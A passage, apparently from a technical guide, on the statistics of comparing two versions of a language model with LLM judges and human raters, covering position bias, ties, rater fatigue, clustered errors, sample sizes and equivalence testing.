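However, the published counts imply that the judge also named a winner in at least 60% of the pairs where both the scores and the reference ratings were tied. Kim and colleagues saw the opposite tradeoff when they gave people fewer categories. A coarser scale yields fewer false preferences because it records fewer differences of any kind.

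### Measuring false alarms and sensitivity together

The table uses Thurstone's model to show how much sensitivity a test loses under a strict rule for ties. It assumes a d′ of 0.2 between the versions and a placebo that pairs two fresh answers from one version. The last column applies to a tester who drops ties and checks whether one version wins more often than the other.

| Threshold τ | Placebo pairs with a winner | New version wins | Old version wins | Comparisons needed, relative to a forced choice |
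|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 100% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 48% | 28.6% | 19.8% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 16% | 10.2% | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.36% | 0.15% | 14 |

A moderate threshold for reporting a preference instead of a tie helps a little, because it discards choices that are mostly noise. A threshold strict enough to eliminate nearly all false preferences requires many times more comparisons. Testers cannot set an LLM judge's threshold directly, so a forced choice is usually safer for detecting small uniform changes, though allowing ties has advantages for detecting rare ones.

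Real judges do not always follow this pattern. In the main study by Usami and colleagues, the judges also compared each better answer with a worse one of similar length. The strict prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices from 168 to 120 out of 204, while ties rose from 1 to 67 and wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. Under Thurstone's model, these counts imply that τ rose from 0.01 to 0.84 while d′ fell only from 1.33 to 1.16, so the strict prompt mainly raised the judge's threshold for picking a winner.

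With Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt reduced correct choices from 178 to 162 and increased wrong choices from 23 to 28. The estimated d′ fell from 1.66 to 1.35, so this judge seems to have become worse at telling the answers apart. Both estimates are rough because they treat all pairs as equally far apart and the 204 judgments come from only 102 prompts. The two judges that Usami and colleagues added later lost almost nothing under the strict prompt.

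In the most favorable case, a judge can have both few false alarms and high sensitivity. Usami and colleagues gave three judges pairs of short programs and asked which was correct on more inputs. All three called it a tie whenever the programs were written differently but did the same thing. Two of the judges also picked the correct program over a faulty one in 95% to 100% of comparisons, according to the published rates, and the third passed the same sensitivity check.

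 The question had a definite answer there, which a question about tone or tact does not.

A tester therefore needs two sets of control pairs for every judge and judging prompt: placebo pairs to measure false alarms, and pairs with a small known difference, such as answers edited to flatter slightly more, to measure sensitivity. Both sets should use the kind of prompt that matters for the update, because an average can hide poor performance on one kind of prompt. In the study with 485 prompts, the judge under the strict prompt agreed with the benchmark in 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions.

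## How do the order of answers and tired raters distort the result?

Many LLM judges favor whichever answer they read first, or the one they read second. If the tester always puts the new version in the favored position, it wins even if the update changed nothing. Showing each version first in half the comparisons prevents this, but a strong position bias still hides small changes. Tired raters who start to guess also hide small changes, although there is little evidence on how often this happens.

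### Position bias in Thurstone's model

Position bias fits into Thurstone's model as a constant bonus c for the first position, measured in the same units as d′:

P(choose new, shown first) = Φ((d′ + c)/√2)

P(choose new, shown second) = Φ((d′ − c)/√2)

A negative c means the rater favors the second position. Suppose c is 2 and the two versions are identical. The new version wins 92% of comparisons if it always comes first and 8% if it always comes second. If each version comes first half the time, the win rate is 50%, as it should be.

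Now suppose the new version flatters slightly more, with a d′ of 0.2. An unbiased rater would pick it as the more flattering one 55.6% of the time. With a c of 2, the rater picks it 94.0% of the time when it comes first and 10.2% when it comes second, which averages 52.1%. The rater's impressions of flattery are the same as before, but the position bonus is usually too large for them to change the choice. For small differences, the win rate exceeds one half by about

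0.28 × d′ × e^(−c²/4)

so a c of 2 cuts the visible effect to 37% of its size.

A smaller effect takes more comparisons to detect. The figures in the table are for a d′ of 0.2, 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a test for an increase only. A test for a change in either direction needs roughly 30% more comparisons.

| c | New version wins when first | New version wins when second | Overall win rate | Comparisons needed, orders analyzed separately | Comparisons needed, order ignored |
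|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 490 | 490 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 28.6% | 54.4% | 580 | 720 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 1,040 | 2,550 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 2.4% | 50.6% | 2,900 | 24,000 |

The last two columns show different analyses of the same votes. A tester who ignores order treats every comparison as a coin flip under the null hypothesis. But when c is 2, position decides most of the choices, so the number of wins varies much less than it would if each choice were a coin flip. Analyzing each order separately takes this into account. In effect, it tests whether the new version wins more often when it comes first (94.0%) than the old version does when it comes first (89.8%).

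Software often randomizes the order separately for each comparison, so the new version may come first in 53 of 100 comparisons. If the tester ignores order, this random imbalance adds noise to the result, and the number of comparisons needed at a c of 2 rises to about 3,560. It is better to split the orders exactly in half and record which order the rater saw each time.

With that record, the tester can also estimate both quantities. If w₁ is the new version's win rate when it comes first and w₂ its win rate when it comes second, then

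d′ = [Φ⁻¹(w₁) + Φ⁻¹(w₂)]/√2

c = [Φ⁻¹(w₁) − Φ⁻¹(w₂)]/√2

In the example, these formulas give a d′ of 0.2 and a c of 2. The usual formula, applied to the overall win rate of 52.1%, gives a d′ of only 0.07.

### Why close answers suffer most

Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to earlier experiments cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Thurstone's model predicts this even if c, the bias toward the first answer, stays constant. If c is 1, a version that is better by three standard deviations (d′ = 3) wins 99.8% of the time when its answer comes first and 92.1% when it comes second. At a d′ of 0.2, the better version wins 80% of the time when its answer comes first and 29% when it comes second.

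Two versions of one model usually give similar answers, which is close to the worst case for bias from answer order. This fits the finding of Usami and colleagues that when judges preferred one of two equally good answers, they were largely favoring its position.

### How biased current judges are

Most of the LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) favored the answer shown first. Judges tested in 2026 differ in which position they favor and how strongly they favor it.

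Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three model judges compare summaries of the same text in both orders at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position both times in 273 pairs and the first in 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in 68 and the first in 38. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured position bias on answers they assembled from true and false statements. Both studies report the bias as a shift in log-odds, which the table converts to c.

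| Judge | Study | Favored position | Size of c | How often that position wins between equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | Second | 0.2 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Xu and colleagues | First | 0.3 | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | Xu and colleagues | First | 0.9 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | Second | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Xu and colleagues | Second | 1.1 | 79% |
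| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | Second | 3.3 | 99% |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is consistent with no bias. Zhang and colleagues also let their judges declare a tie, so their percentages apply only to comparisons with a winner. Even so, the percentages vary very widely. A tester who used Claude Haiku 4.5 on these summaries would learn almost nothing from each comparison about a small difference.

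In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini gave answer A the majority of its votes on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias toward the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and GPT-4o every answer B, so the judge may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Xu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini strongly favors the second position is therefore more credible.

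Position bias may still affect comparisons of model versions, although *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concludes that it is now negligible. That conclusion rests on a test in which five judges saw pairs of identical answers and could call a tie. The shares of choices for the first and second positions never differed by more than 0.04. But judges nearly always call exact copies a tie, which gives position bias little chance to appear, so the result doesn't extend to version pairs. On ordinary pairs in the same study, judging both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the extra ties this method produces, but the gain still suggests that order mattered.

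*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the same Gemini model a position-bias score of 0.125, although the paper's scale may not match Soumik's. The model's verdicts were also repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.988. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study, 0.992, and one of the worst position-bias scores, 0.192. A judge that always favors the same position will give the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated in the same order, so the tester has to reverse the order to find the bias.

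*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that reversing the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen-3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Some of these inconsistencies are probably random, since a judge can change its verdict even when the order stays the same.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of such data, with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges that were shown the answers in both orders. The fitted position effects again varied widely in size and direction. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge will have the bias someone else measured on different prompts, and should measure it on their own comparisons.

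### Averaging, ties and modeling

The simplest correction is to have the judge read each pair in both orders and count both verdicts. Each version then appears first exactly half the time, but as the example showed, averaging the verdicts does not recover the effect that position bias has hidden.

A stricter rule, which Soumik tested, counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. It requires twice as many judgments. Suppose again that d′ is 0.2 and c is 2, and that the two readings are independent. The new version wins both readings in 9.5% of pairs, the old version wins both in 5.4%, and 85% are ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives the new version a win rate of 52.1%, while dropping them gives 64%. An unbiased rater would have chosen the new version 55.6% of the time, so the first figure is too low and the second is too high.

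The rule still works well for detecting whether the versions differ. A test of the split among the decided pairs needs about 520 pairs, or 1,040 judgments, the same number as analyzing each order separately. But a tester who sees the 85% tie rate may conclude that the versions are nearly the same, when the ties come from the judge's position bias.

If new answers are easy to generate, judging 1,040 different pairs once, half in each order, is better than judging 520 pairs twice.

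The tester can also estimate the bias and remove it, as both BayesJudge and DIAL do. In the version that Cai and colleagues use,

log-odds of choosing the new version = s_new − s_old ± b

Here s_new − s_old is the gap between the versions, and b is the judge's position bias, which is added when the new version comes first and subtracted when it comes second. The average of the log-odds from the two orders is the gap, and half their difference is the bias. If the new version always came first, a large gap alone or a large bias alone could fit the data equally well.

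Cai and colleagues also show that averaging the two orders does not give the same result as modeling the bias. In Thurstone's terms, with a c of 2, averaging makes a true d′ of 0.2 look like 0.07, a d′ of 1 look like 0.40 and a d′ of 2 look like 0.95. Small differences shrink proportionally more. If two successive updates each shifted the model by a d′ of 1, the tester would measure 0.40 for each, but a direct comparison of the first version with the last would give 0.95 rather than their sum, 0.80. Averaging is good enough to detect whether an update changed something, but a tester who wants to compare the sizes of several updates should model the bias.

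When Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the reversed comparisons, making the order very unbalanced, methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting people's choices, while methods with a position term remained stable. Using a single bias term b per judge simplifies the problem, since the bias may be stronger for some pairs than for others. In a simulation where it varied this way, the typical error in the estimated bias rose from 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no bias.

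Position bias is unusually easy to estimate because the tester can swap two answers without changing them. Length is harder to separate from the answer itself. If an updated model writes longer answers and wins more comparisons, the judge may think the new answers are better or may just prefer longer ones. Xu and colleagues proved that the tester can't distinguish these explanations without further information or assumptions, no matter how many comparisons they collect. In 48 sets of real judgments, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how much of the preference was due to quality and how much to length. One solution they tested is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long form to measure how much the judge likes length itself.

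Position bias can also occur when judges score answers one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats such scoring as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks a score from a list. All six judges in the study were biased by where the scores appeared. Testers can balance this out by varying the order of the scores in the list.

### Carryover from one sample to the next

In tasting, the first sample can alter the taste of the second. Traces remain in the mouth and the tongue adapts, so a salty sample makes the next one seem less salty. Food scientists call this carryover. In the 1980s, Michael O'Mahony and colleagues developed sequential sensitivity analysis to predict its effects. For each possible order of samples in a test, the method predicts how strong each sample should taste after the one before it. Two tests can therefore differ in difficulty even if they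 use the same samples and have the same probability of a correct guess. Rinsing between samples reduces carryover but may not eliminate it.

Similarly, an ordinary answer may seem cold to a reader who has just read a gushing one. Unlike position bias, this effect depends on which version's answer came first, and balancing the order does not fully cancel it. Suppose reading the new version's answer first makes the old version's answer seem less flattering by k standard deviations, while reading the old version's answer first has no effect. With the orders balanced, the estimated d′ is the true d′ plus k/2. If the true d′ and k are both 0.2, the estimate is 0.3.

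If the order is balanced, carryover cannot create a difference between identical versions, because each version's answers affect the other's equally. It can only distort the size of a real difference, so it matters less for detecting a change than for measuring one.

People who compare chatbot answers may not have a position bias. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of answers, randomized which answer appeared on the left, and found no preference for either side.

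Human raters can also carry an impression over from one pair to the next. Giving each rater the prompts in a different random order keeps the same pairs from always following each other. Earlier pairs can't affect an LLM judge that receives each pair in a separate call, but they can if the tester puts several comparisons into one prompt.

### What is known about tired raters

There is very little direct evidence on fatigue in comparisons of model versions. The closest studies either involved a different task or ended before people were likely to be tired.

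Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven 500-tweet batches to 0.60 in the last. Their average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches.

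The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling on autopilot. But the final labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and randomly ordered labels in those proportions would form runs averaging 1.6 labels. The increase is therefore modest, and a change in how often the students used each label could explain some of it.

Other explanations for the falling agreement are at least as plausible as tiredness. Later batches overlapped with tests and end-of-semester work, and the time between the students' labels for the same tweet grew. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students also worked faster over time, but most of the speedup came before agreement dropped. Tiredness may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from those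 of deadlines and scheduling in this study.

Raters can also disagree because the answers are similar, even when they show no sign of reduced effort. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories and made six choices about each pair. On average, two readers agreed on 53.8% of choices, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.07, compared with about 0.72 in earlier work where the stories differed more in quality. The readers kept a stable pace throughout, but the researchers still list fatigue as one possible cause, along with differences in taste and the difficulty of applying the criteria to similar stories.

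Even fresh raters do not read everything. To track what people read, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text until a person moved the mouse over it. People skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones, probably because they often recognized a worse answer before finishing it.

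Raters who skip the end of an answer can miss an update that changes only that part, for example by dropping a safety warning from the last paragraph. The answers in the study averaged fewer than 150 words, and people may well skip more of a longer answer. Each person judged only ten pairs, so the study doesn't show whether people skip more as they tire. The blurred text slowed people down, which may have encouraged them to skip.

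### What guessing costs

A careless choice is easy to add to Thurstone's model. If a rater guesses in a share L of comparisons and judges normally in the rest, then

P(choose new) = (1 − L) × Φ(d′/√2) + L/2

If raters guess on a fraction L of comparisons, guessing multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by (1 − L) and the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − L)². With 20% guesses, a win rate of 55.6% falls to 54.5%, and the tester needs roughly 760 comparisons instead of 490. With 50% guesses, the tester needs about four times as many comparisons as with no guessing.

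Guessing increases the number of comparisons needed even more when raters also have a position bias. At a c of 2, 20% guesses raise it from 1,040 to about 3,040. Without guesses, a strongly biased rater's choices within each order are very predictable, so a small departure is easy to detect. Guesses make the choices less predictable, so the same departure is harder to detect.

If the order of answers is balanced, a tired rater who always clicks the answer on the left affects the win rate in the same way as one who guesses. Long runs of clicks on one side are a warning sign, since an attentive rater without position bias would choose the same side throughout a set of eight comparisons less than 1% of the time.

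To estimate L, the tester can mix in pairs with an obvious difference. Someone who guesses 20% of the time will get about 10% of these wrong, so L is about twice the error rate. Comparing the error rates early and late in a session would show whether raters are getting tired.

Discarding the later part of a session is usually a mistake, even if raters are tired. If raters never guess in the first half but guess 40% of the time in the second, all the votes together are worth 64% as much as the same number from attentive raters, while the first half alone is worth only 50%. Dropping the second half helps only if raters guess more than about 59% of the time in that half. Shorter sessions with more raters would avoid the problem.

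The assumption that tired raters guess at random may be too optimistic. They might instead judge by whatever is easiest to see, such as length or formatting. Their votes would then favor one version, and collecting more votes would not cancel the error.

Another way to gauge how noisy people's choices are is to have them repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. We would expect that rate if each person had a stable preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so agreement could be lower for two similar versions of a model.

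Attentive people also reverse some close choices, so not all of this inconsistency is carelessness. People repeated slight preferences less often (58.6%) than strong ones (73.9%), although with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance. A tester who treated every reversal as a guess would overestimate L.

### LLM judges do not tire, but they vary

An LLM judge does not tire, but its verdicts still vary between calls. In Yagubyan's study, two OpenAI models compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question.

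Most of the variation came from a minority of questions. Half of the questions had a rate of no more than 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. One question reached 56%, which is possible because ties count as a third outcome. Both answers were usually good, so the test resembles a comparison of two similar versions. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to technical differences between calls, but the order of the answers also changed from trial to trial, so position bias may account for part of it.

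Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, but slowly. On average, the majority verdict from 11 calls matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 calls were not enough to reach that level. Making many calls is therefore worthwhile mainly when the tester needs a reliable verdict on one particular pair of answers.

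Random variation between calls does not favor either version, but a change in the judge itself can distort the results more. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If that happens between two tests, the judge's sensitivity, position bias and threshold for a tie may all change, so the results are no longer comparable. BayesJudge would not correct for this, because it assumes that each rater's habits stay the same.

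Within a single test, the distortion is smaller if the tester mixes the prompts and orders evenly over time, since the judge still reads both answers in each comparison. For comparisons across months, the tester should use a fixed, dated version of the judge if the provider offers one. The judging prompt also has to stay fixed, because in Yagubyan's study, rewording it without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

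To check whether the judge has changed, the tester can store past comparisons with their verdicts and have the judge repeat a few hundred of them, in both answer orders, before each new test. If the new verdicts differ from the stored ones more often than two runs on the same day differ from each other, the judge has probably changed. The tester should then have it rejudge the stored answers from earlier updates before comparing their d′ values with the new update's.

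## How many comparisons are needed to find a change, or to rule one out?

A directional test (2-AFC) needs about 490 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.2, and about 680 to show that the difference is no larger than that. A triangle test would need more than 100,000 trials to detect the same difference. Judgments that share a prompt, a pair of answers or a rater carry less information than independent ones, so real tests can need several times as many.

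### From a difference to a sample size

Let p₀ be the share of correct choices that guessing would produce, and p₁ the share expected if the versions differ by the amount the tester wants to detect. For a one-sided test, Christensen gives the required number of comparisons as

n = [(z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.645 standard errors above chance. The true share must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold for the result to be significant 80% of the time.

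With a d′ of 0.2, raters in a 2-AFC choose correctly 55.62% of the time. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497 = 1.241, and the denominator is 0.0562. Their ratio is 22.06, which squared gives 487 comparisons. The table shows the results for other tests and differences.

| d′ | 2-AFC | Unspecified tetrad | Triangle | Duo-trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 56 | 198 | 226 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 710 | 2,740 | 3,090 |
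| 0.2 | 487 | 25,800 | 103,000 | 115,000 |

The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain over chance. For small differences, that gain is proportional to d′ in the 2-AFC and to d′² in the unspecified tests, so the number of comparisons grows as 1/d′² in the 2-AFC and as 1/d′⁴ in the others. If d′ is halved, a 2-AFC needs four times as many comparisons and a triangle test needs about 16 times as many.

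The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it slightly underestimates the number of comparisons needed. Exact binomial calculations give 23, 82 and 496 for the 2-AFC, and 202 for the triangle test at a d′ of 1. Adding trials can also lower power, because the number of correct choices needed for significance has to be a whole number. In Christensen's example of a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9, 297 trials give 80.2% power but 300 give only 77.4%. Power stays at or above 80% from 318 trials on.

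Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal approximation are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact binomial test avoids this problem when the judgments are independent. A tester who wants to check results as they arrive needs a sequential test, because stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm.

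### Which difference to plan for

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises testers to plan for the smallest difference that would change their decision, rather than the difference they hope to report. Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons. Based on that estimate, a two-sided test with 90% power would need 731 comparisons.

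A pilot that small is a poor guide to how many comparisons are needed. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 42% to 69%, so the true difference could be zero or large enough to detect with 75 comparisons. A pilot is more useful for checking how often raters call a tie or how strongly judgments on the same prompt agree.

In Lee's data from Arena, even different models sometimes differ only slightly. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes each, six had win rates between 40% and 60%. The typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power. Two versions of one model may well be even closer and need more votes.

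Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 comparisons, the new version needs 59 wins to be significantly ahead in a one-sided test, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.32. If the true d′ is 0.2, the test will miss it 72% of the time, and every significant result will overstate it by at least 60%.

### Why 1,000 judgments may be worth only 300

Two judgments by the same rater tend to agree more than two judgments by different people, because the rater brings the same tastes to both. If each rater makes m judgments and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of

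1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 20 raters make 50 judgments each and ρ is only 0.05. The factor is 3.45, so the 1,000 judgments are worth about 290 independent ones.

Judgments also form clusters when they concern the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to this problem. For a win rate based on n judgments, the formula is approximately

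SE = (1/n) × √[sum over clusters of (wins in the cluster − expected wins)²]

A cluster's expected number of wins is the overall win rate times its number of judgments. The judgments' deviations from that rate largely cancel before their sum is squared if the judgments are independent, but add up if they agree.

For example, suppose ten raters each judge the same 50 pairs of answers, one pair per prompt. The new version gets 8 of 10 votes on 30 prompts and 2 of 10 on the other 20. That is 280 wins in 500 judgments, or 56%. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which makes the result look clearly significant. With prompts as clusters, the expected number of wins per prompt is 5.6, and the standard error is

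(1/500) × √(30 × 2.4² + 20 × 3.6²) = 4.2 percentage points

The win rate is now only 1.44 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant.

The correction can be just as large in practice. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each question in several languages. On RACE-H the ratio was only 1.10. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering by the unit the tester sampled at random, such as the passage.

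Lee found almost no clustering by prompt on Arena, where users write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. That finding does not apply to a developer who collects many votes on each prompt in a fixed set.

Clustering by rater can matter even more. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled human ratings to simulate a comparison between a good model and a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored these batches, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy, but when it kept them together, it took 2,500.

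### When clustering can be ignored

Whether clustering causes false alarms depends on what the tester wants to rule out. Suppose the two versions are identical, the order of answers is balanced, and every judgment concerns a freshly generated pair. Then each rater has a 50% chance of choosing the new version on every prompt, whatever the rater's tastes. The judgments are independent, so clustering adds no false alarms to the ordinary test.

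In the example above, the raters all judged the same pair of answers on each prompt. Their agreement could have come from which answers happened to be sampled, so the tester has to cluster the votes by prompt. If each vote had used a newly sampled pair, such strong agreement within prompts would be evidence that the versions differ. The tester would still need the clustered standard error to judge whether the new version is ahead on average.

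Food scientists often use the beta-binomial model when tasters repeat a test. It gives each taster their own probability of a correct choice, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The number of correct choices then varies more from taster to taster than a binomial distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. The variance grows by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, and the tester estimates ρ from the data. A chance-corrected version takes into account that nobody's true probability in a triangle test lies below one third.

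Christensen points out that overdispersion does not make the ordinary test for a difference too lenient, since everyone guesses when the products are identical. It can make a test for similarity too lenient, because the null hypothesis there is that a noticeable difference exists, and people may vary in how well they notice it. Using the same raters repeatedly is therefore a greater concern for a developer who wants to rule out a change than for one who wants to find one.

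For scores from several versions, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method with a mixed-effects model:

score = overall average + effect of the version + effect of the cluster + effect of the question + noise

With two versions, it gives the same results as Miller's formulas if questions within a cluster are all equally correlated. The question term is essential because it accounts for all the models having answered the same questions. When Mandujano Reyes left it out of a comparison of six models, the standard error of the differences rose from 0.0130 to 0.0157.

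### What more prompts, answers and raters buy

The earlier formula for the variance of an average difference shows where extra judgments help most. As an invented example, suppose raters score the answers and V_prompt is 0.3, V_answer is 0.5, V_rater is 0.01 and V_reading is 1. The last column gives the difference that a one-sided test would detect with 80% power, which is 2.49 standard errors.

| Design | Prompts | Answer pairs per prompt | Raters | Judgments | Smallest detectable difference |
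|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| Twice the prompts | 400 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.17 |
| Twice the answers | 200 | 2 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.18 |
| Twice the raters | 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.18 |
| Ten times the prompts | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| Ten times the answers | 200 | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| Ten times the raters | 200 | 1 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.16 |

Adding prompts helps most because each new prompt also adds new answers and new readings. But with five raters, even an unlimited number of prompts would not reduce the smallest detectable difference below 0.11.

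Miller gives a similar example without raters, in which two models each answer 198 right-or-wrong questions. With one answer per question, the smallest difference the test can detect is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points. By the same formula, asking 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2 points. Extra answers per question are still a good choice if new questions are hard to write or the tester cares only about a fixed list.

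Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior under test. In one example, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, because the model gives the same answer every time to questions where its answers used to vary.

In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, using many raters per item, sometimes 100, often worked best. The simulations measured how closely a model matched the whole spread of human opinion, which a few raters cannot show. A developer who wants to know whether an update offends a minority of users should likewise spend more of the budget on raters for each item.

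More verdicts do not help if the judge has a consistent preference that people don't share. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference. It measured how many verdicts a judge needed before its winner matched people's in at least 95% of random samples. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts for each of 22 pairs, often fewer than human voters needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reach 95% on six pairs at any sample size tested, because the win rate from its verdicts was too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it.

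### Judging sets of answers

Having raters judge sets of k answers at once multiplies d′ by up to √k. With sets of 25 answers, a d′ of 0.2 can rise to 1. A 2-AFC test then needs 21 judgments instead of 487, but each judgment covers 25 pairs of answers, so the rater reads 525 pairs instead of 487. A triangle test needs 198 trials instead of 103,000, which reduces the total reading by about 95% even though each trial contains 25 times as much text.

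The gain is smaller if the impressions within a set are correlated, for instance because the rater's mood affects all of them. With a correlation of ρ, the factor is

√[k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)]

When ρ is 0.1, using sets of 25 multiplies d′ by 2.7 instead of 5, and no set size can multiply it by more than 3.2.

### Testing many attributes at once

A developer may want to ask about 20 attributes, such as flattery, hedging and coldness. The Bonferroni correction tests each attribute at 5%/20 = 0.25%, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the attributes are related. At a d′ of 0.2, this raises the number of comparisons per attribute from 487 to about 1,050. With 100 attributes the number rises only to about 1,350, so correcting for a long list takes fewer extra comparisons than one might expect. Most of the work comes from asking about every attribute.

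Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold.

Comparing several versions requires the same care, because four versions make six pairs. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19.2% of runs, compared with 4.2% after a Bonferroni correction. In the comparison of six real models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after.

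A strict correction can be the wrong priority for a safety check, because a false alarm only leads to a second test, while a missed change may put a harmful model into use. The developer could instead test each attribute at the 5% level, expect about one false alarm for every 20 attributes that haven't changed, and repeat the test on new answers for every attribute that shows a significant difference. The first round then misses fewer real changes than it would with a strict correction, and the second removes most false alarms.

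### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A test may show no significant difference only because it was too small. A developer who takes such a result as proof that nothing changed therefore has an incentive to run small tests.

In an equivalence test, the tester first chooses a limit, say a d′ of ±0.2, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference between the versions is at least that large. The versions pass only if the data reject both a d′ of 0.2 or more and a d′ of −0.2 or less, each at the 5% level. This procedure is called "two one-sided tests" (TOST). In practice, the versions pass if the 90% interval for d′ lies entirely within the limits.

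In a 2-AFC, a d′ of ±0.2 means win rates of 44.4% and 55.6%. If the versions really are the same, the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.0562² ≈ 680

The value 1.282 replaces the earlier 0.842 because the test can now fail through either too few wins or too many, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% for each. With 680 comparisons, the new version must win between 324 and 356 to pass.

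The answers to "is there a difference?" and "is it small enough?" can come in any combination, as the table shows.

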